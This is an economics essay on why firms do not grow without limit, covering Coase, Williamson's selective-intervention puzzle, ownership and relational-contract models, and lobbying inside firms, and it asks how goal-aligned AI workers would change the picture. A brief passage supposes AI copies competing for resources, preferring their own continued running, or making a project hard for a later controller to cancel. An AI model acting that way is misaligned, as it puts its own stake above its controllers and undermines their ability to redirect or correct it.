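# Limits to firm size, the selective-intervention puzzle, and what they show about unified control

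## Why one firm does not run everything

The limits to firm size are the forces that stop a company from growing until it carries out all the production in an industry or a whole economy. Economists have written about them for more than a century, and the hardest part is the puzzle of *selective intervention*, which means leaving a firm's units alone as if they were independent and overriding them only when that raises total value. A firm that could do this would never do worse than the same units under separate owners, so merging everything should be profitable, yet this hasn't happened. Many economists attribute the limits to the private interests of the people inside firms, which is why some writers now expect firms staffed by AI to escape them.

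### Firms, divisions and headquarters

A firm puts people and equipment under one authority. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) gave the example of a workman who moves to another department because someone orders him to, not because relative prices have changed. Coase described an employee as agreeing, for a wage, to obey the employer's directions within certain limits. That one contract replaces the many contracts independent traders would have to make with each other.

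Large firms usually split into *divisions*, units with their own managers and accounts, each of which might make one product or serve one region. *Headquarters* sets policy, appoints the division heads and shares out investment money among the divisions, which is known as the internal capital market. A firm built this way is a *multidivisional firm*. When one division supplies another, such as an engine works supplying a car plant, the firm has to set a price for its own accounts, called the *transfer price*. No money leaves the firm, but the transfer price affects how much profit each division shows, so managers whose pay depends on their division's profit care a great deal about it.

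That is a small instance of a *principal-agent problem*. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has their own aims and whose actions or knowledge the principal cannot fully observe. Owners have this problem with managers, and headquarters with divisions. Conversable Economist's *Some Ruminations from Mars on Organizations and Informal Jobs* (2020) reprints a passage in which Herbert Simon pointed out that most people in a modern economy are employees, and that those who buy and sell supposedly do it for the firm "rather than in their own interest, which might be quite different".

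### Coase's question

Coase argued that managers are needed because markets cost something to use. In the textbooks of his day, prices coordinated the whole economy, which would make managers unnecessary. But to use a market, someone has to find out what the prices are, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. Long-term contracts avoid some of this, but a buyer can't say years ahead exactly what he will want, and would rather leave the details open and decide later.

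Later economists added the danger of depending on one trading partner. In their chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts retell the case of Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors and in the 1920s refused to build plants next to the factories it served. Klein, Crawford and Alchian, who made the case famous, thought Fisher feared that General Motors would squeeze its margins once the plants were built, a worry that a single owner of both companies would not have.

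But if organising work inside a firm saves these costs, Coase asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" He answered that a firm expands until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as making the same exchange on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise. Suppose each purchase on the market costs $10 in searching and haggling. Organising the first few transactions inside the firm costs $4 each, but each further one costs slightly more. The firm keeps bringing transactions inside until the next one would cost $10 to organise, and it buys the rest on the market.

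The argument then depends on why the internal cost rises, which Coase explained only briefly. Each extra transaction may cost more to organise. The person in charge may make more mistakes and fail to put labour and equipment to their best use. A large firm may also have to pay more for what it hires, because small firms have other attractions. Coase cited writers who thought that able men would rather head a small business of their own than a department of a big one. He expected organising costs and mistakes to grow as a firm's work spread over more places, became more varied, and faced prices that were more likely to change.

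Inventions could raise or lower the limit on firm size. The telephone makes it easier to direct a distant branch, which favours large firms, but it also makes it easier to deal with a distant supplier. Coase noted that firms would shrink if the telephone cut the cost of using markets by more than it cut the cost of organising. Any technology that makes communication cheaper could likewise have either effect.

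Coase thought that by "diminishing returns to management" economists probably meant rising organising costs and growing mistakes. Knight had already complained in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that economists often mentioned the subject but hardly ever studied it, and he called his own treatment vague and unsatisfactory. He thought uncertainty sets the limit on a firm's size. To imagine one man adequately managing a business of indefinite size and complexity, he wrote, is to imagine a world with no effective uncertainty. Yet Knight also saw that managers cope by judging people instead of problems. In his account, what we call control consists mainly of picking somebody else to do the controlling. This is slightly at odds with the limit he proposed, since a boss who delegates well doesn't have to grasp the whole business.

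Most of these explanations concern how much one mind can handle. Only the wish to be one's own master concerns what people want, and it would not apply to workers who did not care whom they worked for.

### The dominance argument

Coase also gave a rule for takeovers. Firm A will absorb firm B only if A's cost of organising B's work is no more than B's own cost plus the cost of trading on the market. He thought A would probably be worse at organising that work than B. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, questioned why A would need to organise it at all, since B's managers could carry on doing so under A's ownership.

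1. Take two independent firms that together produce a certain value.
2. Merge them under one owner, and tell both sets of managers to carry on exactly as before. The two units still produce the same value.
3. Give headquarters the right to overrule either unit, and have it use that right only where joint action is worth more than separate action.
4. The merged firm now does as well as the two firms did whenever headquarters stays out, and better whenever it steps in. It is never worse.
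5. Repeat with a third firm, a fourth and so on, until one firm owns everything.

This is a dominance argument, in which one option beats another because it is never worse and sometimes better. Let S be the value the units produce in given circumstances when they run separately, and J the value they produce under joint direction. The merged firm gets whichever is larger, and the average of max(S, J) across circumstances can't be lower than the average of S.

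Suppose the two units earn 100 a year between them when they run separately. Under joint direction, they would earn 120 in one year out of five, when a change in demand calls for a coordinated response, and 80 in the other four, because headquarters knows less about each business than the managers on the spot. Two separate firms would then average 100 a year, a firm that headquarters always directs would average 88, and a firm in which headquarters steps in only in the years when coordination raises earnings would average 104.

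The older explanations do not easily refute this argument. Williamson replied that merging two firms does not add to the total uncertainty Knight worried about, and that the merged firm need not send every decision to the top. He raised the same objection to his own 1967 theory, in which firms stop growing because messages degrade as they pass through layers of management. That theory drew on experiments by the psychologist F. C. Bartlett, who had eighteen people redraw an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and ended up with a recognisable cat. The comparison with a hierarchy is fair if every report goes up and every order comes down, but a firm that leaves its units alone sends far fewer messages.

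Williamson's reply may be a bit too quick, though. Headquarters is to intervene only "upon a showing of expected net gains", but showing a gain takes reports from both units and time to read them. Still, a headquarters that knew how little it knew could leave the units alone, and the merged firm would then do as well as the separate ones. So the cost of information alone seems to limit what a merger can gain. It makes the merger a net loss only if headquarters overrates its own judgement or spends more on information than the information is worth.

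Competition law stops many mergers, but that doesn't explain why a merger would be inefficient. Customers can also stop an acquired firm from carrying on as before, even if its new owner tells it to. If a carmaker buys its parts supplier, rival carmakers may take their orders elsewhere. Williamson noted this but set it aside because merging with the rivals too would solve the problem, and a single firm that ran everything would have no rivals.

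Milgrom and Roberts concluded that any adequate account of why central management doesn't run everything has to address selective intervention. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) argued that if the steps could be carried out, the combined firm "can never do worse". The logic is valid, so at least one of the steps must fail in practice. Either the units operate differently once they have a common owner, or headquarters intervenes even when doing so brings no net gain. Williamson's explanation is that nobody can make the necessary promises believable.

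### Three families of cost

Members of an organisation fail to act together either because they do not want to or because they do not know how to, according to *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015), a survey of economic models and business failures. The survey includes imperfect commitment, the inability to make a binding promise, among the causes of not wanting to. Imperfect commitment deserves a third category of its own, because the problem starts with the person in charge and can arise even when that person means well.

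*Interest costs* are losses that arise because members of an organisation want different things. They include the losses caused when a division head exaggerates a pet project's prospects to get funding, and the money headquarters spends on auditors to catch the exaggeration.

*Commitment costs* are losses that arise because people with authority cannot bind themselves not to use it. Headquarters might promise a new product team three years without interference, then step in after one bad quarter, sincerely believing that this case is special. A team that expects this will choose projects that look good within a quarter. The team's expectation causes the loss, so the loss can occur even in years when headquarters does not interfere.

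*Information costs* are losses from gathering, sending and processing knowledge, and they arise even when everyone wants the same thing. They include the salaries of people who compile reports, delays while decisions wait in a queue, and the honest mistakes of a manager who has too much to read.

Even a small amount of any of these problems would cancel the merger's gain in the example above, where selective intervention raised the average from 100 to 104. If weaker effort or short-sighted projects cut what the units earn in the years they are left alone from 100 to 95, the average falls back to 100. One mistaken intervention every five years would have the same effect, as would spending 4 a year on headquarters and its reports.

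The cause of a real failure is rarely obvious. When a warning from a factory reaches headquarters too late, the plant manager may have delayed it to protect a bonus, or may have sent it promptly to someone with two hundred other messages. The useful test is whether the loss would still have happened if everyone involved had wanted the same result.

### What it takes to share a goal

That question requires a strict definition of "wanting the same result". Here, a member of an organisation is *goal-aligned* if they rank outcomes exactly as the organisation's controller does, whichever person, copy or unit gains. Few human organisations come close to this. In *Markets, Bureaucracies and Clans*, Ouchi (1980), following Simon, doubted that people in organisations often have even a common understanding of the goals.

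Obedience is a much weaker condition than goal alignment. Coase's employee follows directions within limits, and can follow every one while keeping quiet about a cheaper method that would make his job unnecessary. A goal-aligned worker would mention the method, and would also know what to aim for when the instructions don't cover a situation, which happens all the time in any complicated business.

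Loyalty to a *role goal* is not enough either. A role goal is a target attached to one post or division, such as its budget or score. Garicano and Rayo describe a powerful division manager who buys components that suit his division when standard ones would lower costs across the company. He may be doing well at the job he thinks the firm gave him, since nothing in the example requires him to be lazy or greedy.

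AI workers can also have conflicting goals, even when they are copies of the same system running the same software. If each copy is instructed to "make your project succeed", "your" refers to a different project for each, and the two will compete for money and attention much as human managers do. The same conflict arises if a copy prefers its own plan to the other's, or would rather be kept running itself than have the other kept running. One way to check for this is to swap the names. If copy A prefers "A's plan wins" to "B's plan wins" when the controller is indifferent between them, then A is not goal-aligned, however similar the two copies are in every other way.

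Goal-aligned members can still disagree, because the definition rules out only conflicting goals. They may know different things, draw different conclusions from the same facts, or misunderstand each other.

### From one big firm to a whole economy

The puzzle applies to any *unified control*, meaning an arrangement where one authority holds the final right to decide over all units, whether or not it uses that right. Coase had a whole economy in mind from the beginning. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), he recalled that Lenin had said Russia's economic system would run as one big factory, and that many Western economists thought this impossible. Yet the West had factories too, some of them very large, and managers ran them by plan.

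Garicano and Rayo point out that the choice between headquarters and divisions repeats an old dispute over socialism. Friedrich Hayek held that a planner could never collect all the local knowledge that a market uses. Oskar Lange answered that central allocation could do what the market does and improve on it by accounting for effects that separate firms ignore. Lange's reply is nearly the dominance argument applied to a whole country.

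An authority that ran an economy through goal-aligned AI workers would test that reply more cleanly than any state has, because its workers would have no conflicting interests. It would also lack the outside market that protects ordinary firms from their own mistakes. Coase observed that firms arise voluntarily because they are a more efficient way to organise production, whereas a state imposes its planning on industry. A firm that has taken on too much can go back to buying on the open market, and if it doesn't, cheaper rivals may take its customers. An authority over everything would have no rivals and no outside prices to compare its costs with, so it could expand far past Coase's stopping point without finding out.

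## Williamson's argument against selective intervention

Williamson looked for the flaw in the dominance argument by writing out the terms of a merger that ought to change nothing. In chapter 6 of *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, a manufacturer buys one of its suppliers from the man who owns and runs it, and keeps him on as manager. They agree on a price for the machines and a formula for the transfer price. The manager keeps whatever his division earns after paying its operating costs, its research and a charge for wear on the machines. Economists call such rewards *high-powered incentives*, meaning that they rise nearly one for one with the value a person creates, as an owner's do. He runs the business as before, except that when the buyer wants a change in the parts, he must make it or lose his job.

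That exception is the selective intervention, and it is the reason for merging. Williamson had in mind machines that suit only one customer. Two separate firms would haggle over every change because neither could turn to anyone else. He assumed the manager was easy to replace. If the valuable skills were the manager's own, owning the machines would do the buyer little good, because the manager could keep haggling as an employee.

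### Buying a supplier from its owner

After the merger, the manager no longer owns the machines, so he has less reason to maintain them. Suppose an overhaul costs 10 this year and saves 30 in repairs three years from now. An owner would pay for it, but a manager who keeps this year's earnings and may be gone in three years does better to skip it, run the machines hard to save on labour and leave the repairs to his successor. The buyer can set maintenance rules and send inspectors to enforce them, but the supplier needed no inspectors when the manager owned it, so their wages are a new cost of the merger. Concern for his reputation may also restrain the manager, though Williamson doubted that it always would if the gains were large and he could keep them.

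The manager, in turn, has reason to fear the buyer. The buyer could promise him generous earnings to get the machines cheaply, then fire him. A guarantee of employment doesn't help much, because the buyer now controls the accounts and can shrink the manager's earnings by lowering the transfer price or charging the division more for overheads. Nobody can write a formula that fixes the transfer price for good, since conditions change and somebody has to reset it. Both sides can look up a market price for standard parts, but not for specialised ones. The manager can't respond to a poor offer by threatening to withdraw the machines, as an independent supplier could, because he no longer owns them, and the buyer can "reassign" him if he objects.

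A sensible seller expects this, so he gives little weight to the promised earnings and demands the full value of his business at the start. That protects him, but it doesn't fix the incentives, because he is still running someone else's machines for earnings he doesn't expect to keep.

Williamson argued that even an honest owner would find it very costly to prove that it had not manipulated the accounts, so managers would go on suspecting it, and the suspicion alone would weaken their incentive to innovate. Fairness also matters more within a firm. When an independent supplier finds a cheaper process, a customer who asks for a share of the gain because the idea was his will probably get nowhere, but headquarters will find it hard to refuse a sister division that makes the same request. If the project fails, the supply division will ask the other divisions to share the loss on the same grounds.

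Williamson borrowed an example from the economist Branko Horvat about a socialist firm's computer centre that could not cover its costs. The firm's council promised the staff a share in any improvement. A very capable new manager then produced exceptional results, but the council ignored its own decision and divided the surplus as it saw fit, explaining that nobody had known the centre could do so well. Its members thought it intolerable that one group should earn so much more than the others, which is not obviously a selfish motive. The centre went back to making losses. This is only an anecdote, but those losses seem to result from the council's inability to bind itself to its promise.

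Manufacturers in New England tried something close to Williamson's merger around the turn of the twentieth century. Under *inside contracting*, a company provided the floor space, machines and materials and sold the product, while contractors hired their own workers and made the goods for a negotiated piece rate. The contractors neglected the machines. They also held back improvements until they had settled the next contract, presumably because a cheaper process would have given the company reason to cut the rate. Some companies sought cuts at renewal when they thought a contractor was earning too much. Williamson presumed that these problems ended the system, though he did not show it.

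The usual solution is to pay the manager a salary and audit him occasionally. A salaried manager gains little by wearing out the machines, has less to fear from the accounts and makes changes without resisting. He also has less reason to look for savings. The merged firm therefore adapts more easily but has weaker incentives, and Williamson thought this trade-off worthwhile only when the machines were specialised enough to make haggling expensive. When the parts are standard, buying them on the market already works well enough, so a merger weakens incentives without a benefit in return.

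In his Nobel lecture, Williamson reduced the merger to four promises. The buyer promises to let the supplier keep its earnings, to intervene only for a net gain, and to report and divide that gain honestly. The supplier promises to take due care of the machines. He argued that none of these promises is self-enforcing unless both sides and an arbiter who costs nothing know the same facts.

### Buying a supplier that hired managers already run

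Williamson saw that this doesn't explain why the many companies with scattered shareholders and salaried managers aren't all put under one owner. These companies have already lost the owner's drive, so a merger can't take it away.

Williamson looked first at pay and promotion. Salaries follow results after a delay, and a merger gives the buying division more say over how the accounts report those results. An independent supplier is likely to promote people who bargain hard with the customer, but once the customer is a sister division, people who get along with it may be promoted faster. Williamson thought these effects speculative and probably weak, and he put more weight on what he called the costs of bureaucracy.

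One obstacle to selective intervention is the urge to manage. Managers keep overestimating how much complexity they can handle, and Williamson regarded much of this as well-meant. He thought it more reprehensible when they intervene to direct the organisation's resources towards their own goals. His remedy was for firms to bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. A firm that knows it will meddle after a merger should refuse the merger if its advocates can name only small benefits.

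Another obstacle to selective intervention is forgiveness. A firm can drop an outside supplier of standard parts at the first failure, but when one of its own divisions fails, it holds an inquiry and considers a second chance. That's partly an advantage, since headquarters can learn more about a failure inside the firm than about one outside it. But employees see a dismissal as a judgment of their merit, while they can blame a loss in the market on bad luck, so headquarters needs strong evidence before it acts. It also can't easily be patient with the divisions it depends on and ruthless with the rest. Managers who know that headquarters will listen to a plausible excuse don't make the extraordinary efforts that people make when they face ruin in the market.

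Managers who deal with each other for years also exchange favours, some of which do the firm no good. They are reluctant to abolish their own jobs, too. When a division's equipment wears out, its managers ask headquarters to consider each replacement separately, so a unit that ought to close can survive through a series of small decisions that each look reasonable. Milgrom and Roberts later modelled a closely related problem, the lobbying of headquarters.

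These problems have different causes. Back-scratching requires people to have private interests, but an overconfident head office can do damage even if everyone wants the same result. Forgiveness depends partly on private interests, because it reduces effort only among people who would rather not make the effort. Williamson admitted that the study of bureaucratic failure was underdeveloped and called his own examples "merely suggestive". His case for the owner-run supplier is stronger than his case for the supplier with hired managers, because it follows from incentives that are easy to state. The case for the supplier with hired managers depends much more on whether his description of office life is accurate.

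### Ownership as the right to decide what the contract leaves out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, gave the argument a mathematical form that left out office life. They started from the fact that no contract covers everything. A contract can assign some specific rights over a machine, and the owner has all the others. Grossman and Hart called these remaining rights *residual rights of control* and defined a firm as the assets over which it holds them.

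Their example is a publisher who hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention another run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to do it. If the printer owns the press, he can hold out for a better price.

The model has two periods. In the first, each firm's manager makes an investment that no contract can specify, such as the effort of setting up a well-run firm. In the second, both managers see what the circumstances require and bargain over how to use the assets. Grossman and Hart assumed that bargaining costs nothing and that both managers have the same information, so they always agree on the efficient choice, and the extra copies get printed whoever owns the press. Ownership affects only how they divide the gain. But each manager foresees that division when deciding how much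 to invest. If the printer sells his press to the publisher, he expects a smaller share of any later gain and invests less, while she expects a larger share and invests more. The publisher should buy the press if her extra investment is worth more than the investment the printer no longer makes.

The publisher can't make an enforceable promise to intervene selectively, because the promise would have to cover how it uses its residual rights, which are by definition the powers that nobody could list in advance.

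Grossman and Hart's model is neater than Williamson's version and doesn't need neglected machines or doctored accounts. But nobody in it intervenes by mistake, because two fully informed people who bargain at no cost don't make mistakes. Grossman and Hart also assumed that an auditor can learn as much about a separate company as about a subsidiary. Williamson disagreed, because he thought employees of an independent supplier would cover up for it to protect its profits, whereas innocent people in a failing division, who would suffer along with the guilty, would tell the auditors where to look.

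### Promises that rest on reputation

Firms rely on promises that no court enforces, about bonuses, promotions and who decides what. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, treat delegation as one such promise. The boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so the subordinate has authority only as long as the boss finds it worthwhile to keep the promise. Could a headquarters that cared about its reputation promise its managers the rewards they would have earned in the market?

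Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Bringing the Market Inside the Firm?*, proved that it could not. In their model, a worker uses a machine to make something valuable in every period. If she owns the machine, she can threaten to sell the product elsewhere, so the price she gets rises with its value. If the firm owns the machine, it can take the product and pay only what the written contract requires. To copy the market, the firm has to promise her a bonus equal to the price she would have bargained for. Both sides will keep to this only if

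largest bonus − smallest bonus ≤ (S − A) / r

where S is the surplus they produce together in each period, A is the surplus from the best arrangement that doesn't depend on trust, and r is the interest rate. The left side measures the temptation to cheat, which is worst for the firm when it owes the largest bonus and worst for the worker when the bonus is smallest. The right side is what the two would lose, in present value, if trust broke down for good.

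If bonuses range from 0 to 20 and the interest rate is 10 per cent, the arrangement must be worth at least 2 more per period than the best alternative. But a firm that exactly copies the market produces only the market's surplus. Its surplus, S, is then no larger than A, the value of the best alternative, so the promise fails however patient both sides are.

The proof rules out a perfect copy, which the dominance argument requires, but not improvement. Baker and colleagues also describe a case in which even the market rewards a useful activity too weakly. A patient firm can promise more than the market would pay, and the extra surplus gives both sides a reason to keep the promise. Baker and colleagues call this selective intervention and say it can sometimes work.

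In a companion paper, *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2001), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy compare promises inside a firm with promises between firms and find that neither kind is always easier to keep. Bringing a supplier inside the firm helps when market prices swing widely, since an outside supplier is tempted to break an agreement whenever the market price rises above the agreed price. They also find that a mediocre market can prevent a better arrangement inside the firm, because both sides know they can fall back on the market if trust fails.

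Oddly, this implies that a patient authority that owned everything could keep a promise that an ordinary firm could not. The authority would have no market to fall back on, so A would be the surplus from distrustful workers doing the minimum, which could be far below what a copy of the market would produce. The right side would then be positive. The promise would hold only if workers could withhold effort when the authority cheated them.

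In *Solving the "Selective Intervention" Puzzle*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, Crémer (2010) points out that in every solution to the puzzle he reviewed, the principal, who is the owner, acts again after offering the contract and can't commit to acting as a separate firm would. In older contract theory, only the agent acts after the contract is offered. One of the models he included, by Michael Riordan, has an owner who controls the accounts and manipulates them to avoid paying a large reward. Crémer also pointed out that the puzzle runs in reverse. If two separate firms could sign a contract to behave as if they had merged, every merger would be pointless, but such a contract fails for the same reason.

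### Impossible, or only costly?

In *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*, Foss (2006) objected to how Williamson framed the argument. He argued that neglected machines and manipulated accounts make it costly to own a supplier, but not to intervene selectively. In his view, only the owner's broken promises bear on intervention itself. Foss concluded that the "impossibility" is mostly a convoluted way of saying that firms have failures of their own, to weigh against those of markets. He also doubted that firms are always worse at keeping promises. Market promises rely on courts, so a firm may keep its promises better than a market where courts are unreliable.

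I think Foss is right about the word, because Williamson himself writes in his chapter 6 summary that none of the promises is "costlessly enforceable", which is a claim about cost. This weaker claim is enough to defeat the dominance argument, but not to establish a fixed limit on firm size. If intervention is merely costly, some mergers will pay and others won't, and anything that lowers the cost will let firms grow.

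Klein (2006), in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, took Williamson's side and added a cost that neither side had discussed. Even if headquarters convinces its managers that it will leave them alone, customers may not believe it. Klein's examples are Blue Moon, a beer whose marketers worked hard to hide that the large brewer Molson Coors made it, and Chipotle, a restaurant chain that McDonald's once controlled. He took the secrecy as a sign that customers expect big parents to interfere. The secrecy may only mean that some people dislike big companies, and Blue Moon was popular, so its parent evidently hadn't ruined it.

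In a later post, *More on Selective Intervention*, on the blog Notes from a Strategy Scholar, Foss lists things that can restrain top managers, such as unions, concern for reputation and distance from the information they would need. His work with colleagues includes a case study of the hearing-aid maker Oticon, where intervention made a very flat organisation hard to sustain, and a game-theoretic model in which a well-behaved headquarters has to pass up some interventions that would have created value. By contrast, a newer study of his found that subunits carried out strategy better where headquarters intervened often.

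### What the manager's suspicion costs

If the problem is one of cost, the size of the cost matters. Suppose a manager's effort e produces a value of 10e and costs e²/2, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. An owner who keeps the whole return chooses e = 10, where the marginal cost of effort equals its marginal value. This produces a value of 100 at a cost of 50, leaving a surplus of 50.

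Now the owner sells the business and stays on as manager, expecting headquarters to take half the return through the accounts. He bears the whole cost of his effort and keeps 5e, so he chooses e = 5. The value is 50, the cost is 12.5 and the surplus is 37.5. The merger has reduced the yearly surplus by 12.5, so intervention must add more than 12.5 a year on average to make the merger worthwhile. If intervention is useful only once in five years, it must add more than 62.5 each time, which exceeds the business's entire yearly surplus before the merger.

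The loss depends on what the manager expects headquarters to take, so it is still 12.5 even if headquarters takes nothing. It falls sharply as the expected share falls. If he expects headquarters to take a fraction t of the return, the loss is 50t², so a manager who expects to lose a tenth chooses e = 9 and the loss is only 0.5. This supports Foss's reading. A headquarters with a fairly good reputation could absorb many suppliers with little loss, at least from reduced effort.

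### When the manager values the whole return

A kinder owner would not fix this. In Crémer's own model, the owner can see directly whether a manager is able. An able manager then works less hard, because the owner will know his worth even after a bad year. A distant customer who sees only the results would give him a stronger incentive. The owner in this model doesn't cheat anyone, but she can't act as if she didn't know the manager's ability.

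The manager's aims have to change as well. Suppose he is goal-aligned, meaning that he values the whole return no matter who receives it and counts the cost of effort as the controller does. He then compares 10e with e²/2 however much headquarters takes, so he chooses e = 10 and produces a surplus of 50, with no loss. For an AI manager, the cost of effort would be mostly computing time, which the controller pays for anyway.

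Goal alignment would also remove many of the other problems in Williamson's chapter. A goal-aligned manager overhauls the machines because the firm will need them in three years. He doesn't mind a lower transfer price, but he would object to a misleading one, since he may use it to decide what to make. He reports his own unit's failures and recommends closing it if it should close. In Grossman and Hart's model, goal-aligned managers would both invest the efficient amount regardless of who owned the press, because neither would care how they split the gain. In Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model, the firm would not need to promise a bonus that it might later refuse to pay.

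But headquarters can still make mistakes. Suppose the goal-aligned manager expects a one-in-ten chance that headquarters will mistakenly cancel his project after he has done the work, which destroys its value. He now expects a return of 9e, chooses e = 9 and produces an average surplus of 40.5. The loss is 9.5, compared with 0.5 when a self-interested manager expected headquarters to take a tenth. It is larger because a mistaken cancellation destroys value that taking would only have transferred. If the chance of cancellation were one in two, the goal-aligned manager would choose e = 5 and produce an average surplus of only 12.5. The manager who expected headquarters to take half also chose e = 5, so nobody could tell the two apart from their effort alone.

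Headquarters would overrule managers less often if it knew how often it was wrong. Williamson argued that people in charge don't know this, even when they mean well, and aligning everyone's goals doesn't rule out overconfidence. With aligned goals, a manager can object and headquarters can be sure he isn't protecting his job, but it may still think he is wrong.

Alignment inside the firm also doesn't help customers and independent suppliers, who have their own interests and have to guess what headquarters will do next. Crémer cites work on competition between state-owned and private firms, in which a state firm that aims at the public good but can't commit to a production policy may leave society worse off than private firms alone would.

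Finally, the controller may change its mind, or someone else may take over. Suppose a project needs a year of work, and there is an even chance that next year's controller will want something else and drop it. This halves the project's expected return as judged by today's aims, so a manager who shares those aims chooses e = 5. Today's controller would like to bind its successor to finish the project, but it can't, because the residual rights pass to the successor. The manager also has a new reason to misbehave. If he cares about the project as today's controller does, and expects the next one to cancel it, he will want to make it hard to cancel.

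## Models of lobbying inside the firm

Williamson, like Grossman and Hart, based his argument on physical assets such as machines and printing presses. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) objected that a law firm or a software developer may own little of value except the working relationships among its staff. Grossman and Hart's theory either does not apply to such firms or implies that they could grow without limit. Milgrom and Roberts looked for the limit in authority. Once someone at the top can decide who gets which job, budget or salary, everyone below has a reason to spend time trying to influence those decisions.

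*Influence activities* are efforts to sway a superior's decision instead of doing productive work. They include slanting a forecast, keeping information from colleagues and finding out what is on the agenda. Separate firms mostly avoid them. The head of an independent company may envy another company's budget, but nobody has the power to move the money across, so there is nobody to lobby. After a merger somebody does have that power, and managers will lobby for its use even if headquarters has resolved to leave them alone.

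### Why an honest boss still gets lobbied

People with authority can misuse it on their own initiative, by taking bribes, promoting a protégé or giving in to the urge to manage that Williamson described. Milgrom and Roberts accepted that a firm could reduce or even eliminate such misuse by choosing honest and wise people, but even those people still get lobbied.

Managers can't ignore lobbying, because the employees who want something from a decision often know the most about it. A promise to ignore lobbying wouldn't be believable either. Suppose a firm announces that it will promote whoever produces the most this year. By the time the post falls vacant, the year's work is done, and the firm gains more by promoting the person whose training suits the job. Employees foresee this and spend the year polishing their credentials. The firm would lose less if it could bind itself to its original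 rule.

Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, traced the motive to lobby to employment contracts, which usually don't compensate workers for what the firm decides after hiring them. Workers who dislike a decision and can't easily change jobs therefore try to sway it. Milgrom concluded that firms should limit managers' discretion most where a decision matters a great deal to individuals but little to the organisation. For example, a hospital loses almost nothing by using a fixed rota to decide which of two equally good nurses works on Christmas Day.

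Lobbying can persist even when it fools nobody. Gibbons (2009), in *Inside Organizations*, shows this with a simple version of a model that Milgrom and Roberts published in 1988. Headquarters wants to match its investment in a project to the project's quality, while the manager always wants an amount b more than that. Neither knows the true quality. Both will see a report, which equals the quality plus some random error plus whatever the manager has added by lobbying. Headquarters can't observe the lobbying, but it can work out how much a manager in that position would do. It subtracts that amount and then averages the result with its own prior estimate. The manager lobbies up to the point where

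marginal cost of lobbying = 2 × b × w

where w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that headquarters gives the report. Suppose b is 3, w is one half, and an amount L of lobbying costs L²/2, so that its marginal cost is L. The manager then chooses L = 3, at a cost of 4.5. Headquarters subtracts 3 and invests exactly what it would have invested if nobody had lobbied. The manager gains nothing, but he can't afford to stop. If he did, headquarters would still subtract 3 and would invest 1.5 too little.

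Lobbying rises with w, the weight headquarters puts on evidence from subordinates. This is a problem for selective intervention, which depends on headquarters knowing when to step in.

### Two managers and one budget

Now suppose two division managers compete for one budget, which is worth 12 to each of them personally, and each manager's chance of winning equals his share of the total lobbying. If A spends x and B spends y, A can expect

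12 × x/(x + y) − x

If B spends 3, A can expect a net gain of 2 from spending 1, 3 from spending 3, and 2 from spending 6. A's best choice is therefore 3, and the same reasoning applies to B. Each spends 3, for a total of 6, which is half of what the budget is worth to the winner. Both would do better if neither spent anything and each had an even chance of winning, but then either could win with a small amount of lobbying.

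The waste grows with the number of competitors. With n managers, total lobbying is 12(n − 1)/n, which is 9 for four managers and 10.8 for ten. A firm that kept absorbing others and made them all compete for one budget would eventually waste nearly all of the budget's private value. The model is an extreme case because headquarters responds only to the amount of lobbying, not to the merits.

Economists had already studied similar waste under the name *rent-seeking*, mainly the effort firms put into winning tariffs and monopolies from governments. Milgrom and Roberts thought that any central authority causes such waste, and that it was a mistake to presume only governments do.

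### What lobbying costs

The most obvious cost of lobbying is the time and effort it takes, which is the 6 that the two managers spend. Milgrom and Roberts also counted worse decisions and the rules that firms adopt to prevent lobbying.

Lobbying can also make decisions worse. Suppose the firm earns 20 if A gets the budget and 16 if B does. A headquarters that knew this would always choose A. But B wins the lobbying contest half the time, so the firm earns 18 on average and loses another 2. Gibbons's version has no such loss, because headquarters knows exactly how much to subtract. But suppose one manager inflates his forecast by 2 and another by 8, and headquarters can't tell which is which. If it subtracts 5 from both, it underrates the first project by 3 and overrates the second by 3. Milgrom and Roberts's example is the US Congress, which has to rely on the armed forces for information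 about their needs. It can't tell real concern about national security from rivalry between the services or officers' career ambitions.

The rules reduce the firm's earnings even when they work. If the two divisions take turns, nobody lobbies and the firm saves 6, but it earns 18 instead of 20, and the 2 it loses is a cost of preventing lobbying. Real firms restrict access to decision makers, promote by seniority and keep pay differences small. Milgrom and Roberts thought that lifetime employment, narrow pay gaps and seniority allowed Japanese firms to consult their employees widely without inviting too much lobbying. But in general, such rules put some less able people in important posts, and good employees leave because they can't get a rise any other way. A field experiment on Chinese state employees tested another option, hiding who will make the decision.

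Uniform pay may have ruined one attempt at selective intervention. In late 1980, Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in America, bought Houston Oil and Minerals and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid large bonuses tied to production. A Tenneco executive said the company had to "ensure internal equity" and apply one standard of pay to everyone. Within a year Houston had lost 34 per cent of its managers, 25 per cent of its exploration specialists and 19 per cent of its production staff, and Tenneco could no longer keep it as a distinct unit.

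Milgrom and Roberts suggested that employees elsewhere in Tenneco envied Houston's pay, or that executives saw a chance to cut it and did not believe Houston's warnings. If envy was the cause, the failure came from conflicting interests. The executives' disbelief could have been an honest mistake, although they had reason to doubt warnings from people whose pay was at stake. Milgrom and Roberts offered no evidence that would settle which explanation is right.

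### Lobbying between separate firms

Separate firms still face some lobbying. Courts and regulators have some power over them, although a court has to justify its orders by a rule and can't replace a plant manager as headquarters can. Firms also lobby each other. A customer may press its supplier for better delivery slots or first pick of the batches.

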